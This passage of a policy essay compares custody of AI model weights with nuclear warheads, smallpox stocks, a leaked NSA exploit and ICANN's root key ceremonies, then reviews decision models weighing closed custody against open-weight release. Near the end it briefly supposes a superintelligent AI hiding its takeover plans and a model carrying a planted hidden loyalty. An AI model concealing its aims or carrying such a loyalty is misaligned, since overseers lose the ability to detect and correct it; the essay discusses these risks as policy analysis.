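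American officials answered the criticism by saying that they disclose most of the flaws they find (Fortune, December 2017). This is only partly reassuring, because an agency that finds 100 flaws and discloses 90 will probably keep the ones that work best for spying, and those may also do the most damage if they leak. It may also store those ten together, so that one thief can take them all.

### The key behind internet addresses

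A web browser uses the Domain Name System, or DNS, to find the numerical address of the computer behind a name such as example.org. A criminal who forged the answer could send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. Since 2010, engineers have been able to prevent this with a chain of digital signatures that starts at the root, the top level of the system.

Two organisations share the work of signing the DNS root. The American company Verisign uses one key for routine signing, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses a more important key to certify Verisign's. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how Verisign sends ICANN the public part of its keys a month or two before each signing. Neither organisation can sign the whole system alone, and ICANN has to take out its key only four times a year.

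It does so at a ceremony in one of two guarded buildings on opposite sides of the United States. The Czech internet engineer Ondřej Filip has taken part as one of the "crypto officers", volunteers from outside the organisations that run the root. Each building has its own seven officers, and another seven people hold recovery shares. The numbers below come from the hosting company Stackscale and from the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the ICANN unit in charge.

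| Action | Who or what it takes |
|---|---|
| Open the two safes | A different controller for each |
| Open an officer's deposit box, which contains a smart card | Two keys, one from the officer and one from the administrator of the ceremony |
| Use the root key | Smart cards of three of the seven officers, who must stay while the device is on |
| Recover the backups after a disaster | Five of the seven recovery shares |
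| Keep going if one building is lost | The other building, which has its own equipment and backups |

Officers meet regularly, so ICANN requires only three, which makes it easier to hold a ceremony when some are ill. It can demand five recovery shares because almost nobody should ever need them. If three share holders lost theirs, the remaining four could not recover the backups, so each holder has to prove once a year that he or she still has the share.

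The officers could not physically stop a determined ICANN from misusing the key. The arrangement protects the key mainly by making misuse hard to hide. The officers' smart cards stay in ICANN's own building, and the published rules give the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card. ICANN's managers could probably drill open the boxes, but they would have to do it on camera with the help of several employees, and the damage would be obvious at the next ceremony. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists the scripts, logs and photographs that ICANN publishes after each ceremony, along with certificates from outside auditors.

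Its most visible failures have been delays. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by a few days. That April, as the pandemic made travel difficult, IANA added a rule that lets it prepare signatures further ahead and keep them locked away, provided both organisations' executives agree. ICANN had some time to solve both problems because it prepares signatures weeks or months before anyone needs them.

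ICANN can also replace the key, which would eventually make a stolen copy of the old one useless. But the computers around the world that check signatures must trust the new key first, and those that don't will reject correct answers. When LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the April 2025 ceremony, a replacement was under way and about 90% of these computers had accepted the new key. Retiring the old key then could have stopped the internet from working for people who relied on the other 10%.

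### How model weights compare

Model weights resemble EternalBlue more than they resemble the other three.

| Item | Copying | Noticing a theft | Recall | How the danger changes with age | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | Needs rare material and a factory | A count shows that one is missing | Possible if the owner can find it | Falls without maintenance | None in war since 1945 |
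| Smallpox virus | Easy for a skilled laboratory | Hard, since a tiny sample is enough | Impossible once it spreads | Rises as immunity fades | Occasional research |
| Exploit | Instant and perfect | Hard, since the owner still has it | Impossible, but a patch can make it useless | Falls as people install the patch | Secret operations |
| Root key | Its hardware allows only encrypted backups | Hard if someone copies it, but tampering leaves marks | ICANN can replace it slowly | Ends when ICANN replaces it | Four ceremonies a year |
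| Model weights | Instant and perfect, apart from the time to transfer a large file | Hard, since the owner still has them | Impossible | Falls only where defences improve | Millions of requests a day |

The difference that matters most for custody is how often the key or the model is used. ICANN can keep its key behind safes, witnesses and cameras because it rarely needs it. A company that sells access to a model keeps working copies on many servers, which engineers have to repair at short notice. Like other forms of k-of-n control, a key ceremony would suit only the company's rare decisions, such as copying weights to a new site. The company could also keep an unreleased model under stricter rules than one it sells.

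Warheads are also easier to recall and count than copies of a model. Russia could store a returned warhead and later dismantle it. If a company promised to delete its copy of a model, nobody could prove that an employee hadn't kept another. An inspector can count warheads but can count only the copies of a model that somebody has listed.

Some of these items become less dangerous with age, but others may not. WannaCry could not infect a computer whose owner had installed the patch. An old model that finds software flaws likewise becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. But an old model that helps someone make a biological virus may stay just as dangerous, because newer models don't make people immune to that virus. The owner of such a model can't assume its weights are safe to neglect once a better model has replaced it.

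### Why successful custody is harder to see

WannaCry is well known because it disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, but people know much less about the exploits the NSA has kept secret. If the agency had 1,000 exploits and lost 20, its custody was better than WannaCry suggests, but outsiders know neither number. Judging custody by well-known leaks therefore tends to make it look worse than it is.

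Secrecy can also make a custody record look better than it is. The record Allison reports, of no weapons found outside Russia, is impressive, but he admits that nobody knows exactly how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had, so a warhead could be missing without anyone noticing. The smallpox vials near Washington were outside authorised custody for decades, and during that time the storage record looked cleaner than it was.

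ICANN is unusual in publishing records of its uneventful ceremonies too. By April 2025 it had held 57, with no publicly known misuse of the key. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each ceremony carried a 5% risk of a serious failure, there would be about a 5% chance of no failures in all 57. The published procedures are a better reason to trust ICANN than the clean record alone.

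### Lessons for AI companies

Truman and Eisenhower judged each request to move nuclear weapons out of civilian custody mostly by itself, and the exceptions added up. An AI company might similarly send a model's weights first to one trusted data centre abroad, then to a government agency, then to a contractor that needs faster access. Each transfer may be sensible, but after ten of them the original rule no longer holds. A company could instead limit the total number of places that may hold a dangerous model, and require its board to approve any increase.

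The forgotten smallpox vials suggest that the company should also look for copies outside its official stores. Engineers make backups, test versions and fine-tuned variants, and a model left on a neglected server after an old experiment may be as useful to a thief as the guarded original. ICANN's yearly check of recovery shares is a good example to follow, as long as somebody also searches for forgotten copies.

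A holder should warn defenders as soon as it has good reason to think that a dangerous model has leaked, even if the thieves haven't published anything. The NSA's late warning gave Windows users two months to patch their computers. An AI company can't patch a stolen model, but it can tell software makers which flaws the model has found and tell governments what kind of attack to expect. Its managers will be tempted to wait, because admitting a theft could drive customers away. A legal deadline would make it harder for them to delay.

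The Soviet collapse is the hardest case to apply to AI. Russia inherited the codes, the storage sites and most of the people who understood the weapons, and it wanted the warheads back. A bankrupt AI company might have no such successor. Its creditors would want to sell the weights, which could be its most valuable property, and its security staff might leave as soon as it stopped paying them. In the Soviet case, Nunn and Lugar found the money within months, but the guards had to stay at their posts until then.

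A government could prepare for an AI company's failure by setting aside money to pay its security staff and deciding in advance who may take over its models. Giving the models to the largest surviving competitor would be the simplest way to keep them contained. But it would also increase that competitor's power, and its customers and rivals might later regret the choice, as many Ukrainians regret returning their warheads to Russia.

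## Weighing custodian failure against wide release in one calculation

Closed custody of an AI model replaces some dangers with others, as Ukraine's return of its warheads did. A planner can compare these dangers only by measuring them in the same units. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does this with a mathematical model that gives each way of handling an AI model a single welfare score, its benefits minus its harms.

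### Who has to wait

The calculation starts with a laboratory that has already trained an AI model useful to both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, meaning hosted access for people it approves
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the laboratory later publishes the weights
- safeguarded open weights, published at once and set to refuse harmful requests by default
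- minimally restricted open weights, without those defaults

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a spy agency or a well-funded gang, can look for a substitute if the laboratory shuts them out. Opportunistic adversaries would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect their own software, including the water company's engineers.

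Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Commey assumes that their chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long they have waited. If they find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. Rates for separate routes add up, so theft at a rate of 0.25 and rivals' releases at 0.70, for example, would together make 0.95.

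Restriction favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have the restricted capability, counting later years for less. For a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, with a discount rate of ρ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries' total is about two months longer than the defenders'.

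Publication helps everyone, so that advantage doesn't settle whether to publish. After a year of restriction, adversaries would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing at the start therefore adds 39 percentage points to adversaries' chance of having the ability by then, 50 to defenders', and nearly 100 to opportunists', who have almost no other way to get it. With other rates, such as 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would help the adversaries more, adding 82 points to their chance and only 22 to the defenders'.

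### When release overtakes control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less time control keeps them waiting. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to ability, there can be a single rate above which publishing is better than control:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is how much worse publishing would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the ability from the first day. If θ is 0.6, λ* is 0.525 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries would need less than about 23 months on average to get a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is about nine months.

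Sometimes there is no threshold. If publishing would be better even when adversaries had no other source, θ is negative and publishing is always better. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible damage is bad enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better however fast the adversaries are.

Once a hostile state has an equally good model, how long it would otherwise have waited for one no longer matters. Commey shows that safeguarded release is then better than control if its net yearly gain exceeds the discount rate times the one-off loss from publishing a model that nobody can withdraw. The net gain is the harm that defenders prevent plus other benefits, minus extra opportunistic misuse. If the one-off loss is 1 unit, the net gain would have to exceed 0.35 units a year.

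### How likely a head start is to work

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. If defenders do this at a rate of μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The formula multiplies the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit by the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Commey's baseline rate for defenders, μ, is 2.5 a year, which means they take about five months on average. With a one-year window and an adversary rate of 0.95 a year, the formula gives 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. If adversaries need only six months on average, their rate is 2 a year and the defenders' chance drops to about 55%.

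| Length of window | Adversary rate 0.95 | Adversary rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 38% |
| 6 months | 60% | 50% |
| 1 year | 70% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 56% |

Extending the window beyond a year adds almost nothing. With a one-year window and the faster adversaries, doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance from 55% to 71%. A laboratory that wants its head start to work would therefore do better to pay for patching than to delay publication for another year. For hacking, the adversary rate of 2 seems closer to current conditions, since open models trail closed ones by several months, but a spy agency may need less time than that and a small gang may need more.

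Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about defender-first windows. They model a weekly race over software flaws, in which attackers must find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders must find it, write a patch, test it and wait nine weeks for every user to install it. Because attackers have fewer steps, giving both sides a better model at once doesn't help defenders much. When both moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. A head start for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random trials, depending on which model the laboratory released. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 168 days.

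But in this race attackers can get the new model only when the laboratory publishes it. A window of 168 days from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview would have lasted until 22 September, but Zhipu published the comparable GLM-5.3 in August. The 168 days also depend on rates that came from a single AI model, GPT-5.1, playing five security experts. The best window was half as long when the race had one software flaw instead of two.

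### What the full calculation finds

In Commey's full model, harm rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. The model also includes each policy's benefits, such as privacy and competition, and the one-off loss from publishing. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. The table shows how each policy scores with the baseline inputs and how often it does best across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

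| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of settings it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

(The window's length is fixed only in the baseline column. In the other settings, the laboratory chooses whatever length does best, up to two years.)

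Safeguarded release does best in 43.6% of the combinations that Commey chose to test, which is not the probability that it is the right policy. The shares also depend on the ranges used for the inputs. With wider ranges, controlled access does best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access does best in only 7.7%.

The baseline inputs also show where the gap between controlled access and safeguarded release comes from:

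| Part of the score | Controlled access | Safeguarded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.229 | 0.971 |
| Harm from sophisticated adversaries, after defence | −1.617 | −1.030 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.071 | −0.673 |
| One-off cost | 0 | −0.380 |
| Total | −1.459 | −1.112 |

Safeguarded release leads by 0.347, mostly because Commey assumes it brings roughly four times the benefits of control. The lead would disappear if that advantage were cut by slightly less than half, or if the one-off penalty for publishing rose from 0.38 to about 0.73. The range tests vary the assumed advantage, and the widest range goes down to zero, but none covers the case where publishing brings fewer benefits than control.

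Opportunistic misuse affects the result more than the speed of adversaries. Controlled access is the better option in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. It is the better option in 25.3% of settings where adversaries are slowest relative to defenders and 12.9% where they are fastest. A government that could measure only one of these factors might learn more by finding out how many people would misuse an easily available model.

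### Adding the holder's failures

Commey's baseline penalizes open weights because they can't be recalled, but it doesn't penalize controlled access for the risk that outsiders capture or break into whoever holds the model. The range tests add a one-off penalty for controlled access, between 0 and 0.65. Controlled access comes out best in 25.8% of settings when that penalty is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it is in the highest quarter.

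The defender-first window also depends on the holder until the laboratory publishes. With the other inputs at their baseline, a holder cost of about 0.11 is enough to make immediate safeguarded release better than any window. That is less than a third of the cost Commey assigns to open weights, so the window ranks first only if the holder is nearly trouble-free.

The model also excludes common shocks, events that affect several actors at once. This omission can bias the result in either direction. When a rival publishes an open model, adversaries and defenders get it on the same day, but Commey's model treats their waiting times as independent. Suppose defenders gain access only through such releases, at a rate of 0.70, and adversaries gain it through the same releases and also through theft, at a rate of 0.25. Adversaries then spend less time with an ability that defenders lack, and the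 score for controlled access improves from −1.459 to about −1.35, though safeguarded release still scores higher.

A government order that closed several hosted models at once would be one form of common-cause failure. It would make controlled access worse because defenders would lose their tools, while anyone who had stolen a copy would keep it. Commey's one-off cost can include the average damage from such an event, but this requires an estimate of how likely the event is.

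### A simple break-even

A planner who doesn't trust a calculation with thirteen guessed inputs can start with a simpler one that needs three. Let N be the yearly harm from attacks that restriction prevents, minus the yearly benefits it withholds. Let p be the yearly chance that the custodian fails, and L the loss if it does. Restriction is worthwhile if N is greater than p × L.

For example, a 5% yearly chance of a failure that causes 10 units of harm cancels out the benefit of avoiding 0.5 units of net harm a year. A unit could be any amount of harm, such as the damage from one major cyberattack. The table shows how much harm restriction would have to avoid each year under other assumptions.

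| Yearly chance of failure | Loss of 2 units | Loss of 10 units | Loss of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |

The loss, L, should include only damage that publishing the model would have prevented. If a thief posts the weights online, the public is roughly where it would have been after a deliberate release, so this risk reduces N and doesn't belong in L. L does include the harm when an ambulance service loses access to a hosted model, if the service could have run its own copy. It includes a company's abuse of control only if the abuse involves the model in question, not a better one that the company would have kept anyway.

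Restriction also has to remain better than wide release for as long as it lasts, and the chance that the custodian will have failed grows with time. A custodian with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years.

### Why the loss may grow with the lead

Both sides of the break-even calculation depend on how far ahead the holder is. If everyone else already has an equally good model, restricting this one prevents very little, and its holder has no special power to abuse. A longer lead makes attackers wait longer but also makes the holder more dangerous.

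As a custodian's lead over its rivals grows, the danger that it will misuse its model may grow faster than the protection gained by restricting access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. A chief executive who misuses a model three months ahead of its rivals has to succeed before they catch up, and investigators may soon have a comparable model to help them. With a long enough lead, the executive might be able to stop anyone from catching up.

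Suppose that the harm restriction avoids grows in proportion to the lead, while the loss from a failure grows with its square. With a 5% yearly chance of failure, the balance changes like this:

| Lead | Net harm avoided per year | Loss if the custodian fails | Expected loss per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 4 | 160 | 8 | −4 |

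That the loss grows with the square of the lead is an assumption. If it grew in proportion to the lead, restriction would remain worthwhile in every row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that concentrated power is not enough to establish catastrophe without an explanation of how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Courts and inspectors that still work when the holder is a year ahead would lower both the chance of failure and the loss. The table is therefore a reason to strengthen outside checks as a lead grows, even for someone who would never publish the model.

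Wide release may become more dangerous too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that spreading models that can help with AI research increases the number of frontier developers, which makes it harder to agree on a pause. That effect is limited while training a new frontier model requires enormous computing power, but it would grow if AI found ways to train one with much less.

### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

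Commey's sum can't adequately weigh extinction or permanent tyranny as continuing harms, because at a discount rate of 0.35, a harm that lasts forever counts for only about 2.9 times as much as one full year of it. A planner could include such outcomes as one-off losses instead, but would then have to supply their probability and value.

The probabilities are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, multiplies three of them:

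- a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime permanently
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

The article now gives the result as about 0.3% over the next century. In a forum post about the article, Althaus gives the estimate as 1 in 30,000, about a hundredth of that figure. Althaus thinks there could be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of humanity's future.

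The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country was left. If he is roughly right, putting every powerful model under one authority could add more risk than any ordinary failure of custody.

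Estimates of the chance of mass death also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked experts about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, though an authoritarian government need not be permanent.

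A planner needs to know how much publishing a particular model would change these risks, which is a harder question. Suppose publishing raised the chance of extinction by half a percentage point and lowered the chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would have no reason to prefer either policy. A tiny change in either estimate would decide the matter, and nobody can estimate the effect of one release that precisely.

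Very large stakes make this problem worse. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support 10^52 human lives. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a billion lives. If both extinction and permanent tyranny threaten a future of that size, the ambulance service and the hacked hospital are too small to affect the calculation, and a slightly higher guess for one of the two risks decides the result.

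A laboratory that refuses to guess at the probabilities, and so makes no decision, in practice keeps its model closed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, as the engineers who worried about the Challenger launch did. It also argues that the usual objection to acting on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are not tiny.

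Very low risk estimates can be the least trustworthy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of permanent tyranny at 1 in 30,000, but the reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the true risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, some thirty times the analyst's figure. The same correction applies to a developer's estimate that its open model has a negligible chance of helping cause a pandemic.

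Expected deaths can also understate how bad a risk is. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 8,000 expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines safety arguments for a physics experiment, argues that if people would reject an experiment certain to kill that many, they should reject the gamble too. Many would consider the gamble worse, since if everyone died, nobody would be left to recover.

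### Choosing without reliable probabilities

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One response is to look for a policy that does tolerably well under many sets of assumptions, instead of the best policy under one.

Commey's model can illustrate this approach. If the one-off loss from safeguarded release ranges from 0.15 to 0.65 and that from controlled access ranges from 0 to 0.65, with the other inputs at their baseline, safeguarded release is never more than about 0.18 units worse than the best policy. Controlled access can be 1.23 units worse. But if publishing might cause a catastrophe with an expected loss of 5 units, safeguarded release can be more than 4 units worse than the best policy. A policy chosen this way is robust only against the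 possibilities included in the calculation, so the method still requires a judgement about which disasters to take seriously.

Another response is to delay release until more is known. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose that publishing a model would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years, with a 2% chance of also causing damage worth 100 units, and that a year of testing would show whether it would cause the damage. Publishing now is worth 10 − 2, or 8 units. Waiting gives up a year of benefits, but the model is then published only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 98% of 9, or about 8.8 units.

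Waiting is less attractive if the holder might fail during that year. With a 5% chance of failure, waiting is still better as long as a failure would cause a loss of less than about 16 units. Above that, the laboratory should publish now, find a safer holder for the year of testing, or test faster.

Sunstein warns that every option in a decision can risk irreversible harm, including the option to regulate. The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes such a case. If the United States and China together denied everyone else dangerous AI, they might protect the world from a technology that any small group could use to destroy it, but everyone else would then live under their power. The option to publish a model later has no value if whoever holds the model can stop anyone from exercising that option.

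Some irreversible harms are easier to prepare for because smaller versions come first. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that criminals using open models would probably cause limited damage before they caused a catastrophe, and that governments would react strongly to the early damage. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would try to give no warning, so precautions against it have to come earlier. Alexander is therefore willing to wait and see with open weights, though he admits that AI might improve too quickly for a small biological attack to precede a large one.

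But a ban after the first attack would leave the attackers' model in circulation, along with any more dangerous one already published. Waiting for a warning is safer if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Abuse of control may also come without warning, since anyone who planted a hidden loyalty in a model would keep it secret. By Alexander's own test, the audits that might find the loyalty have to begin before anyone has evidence of a plot.
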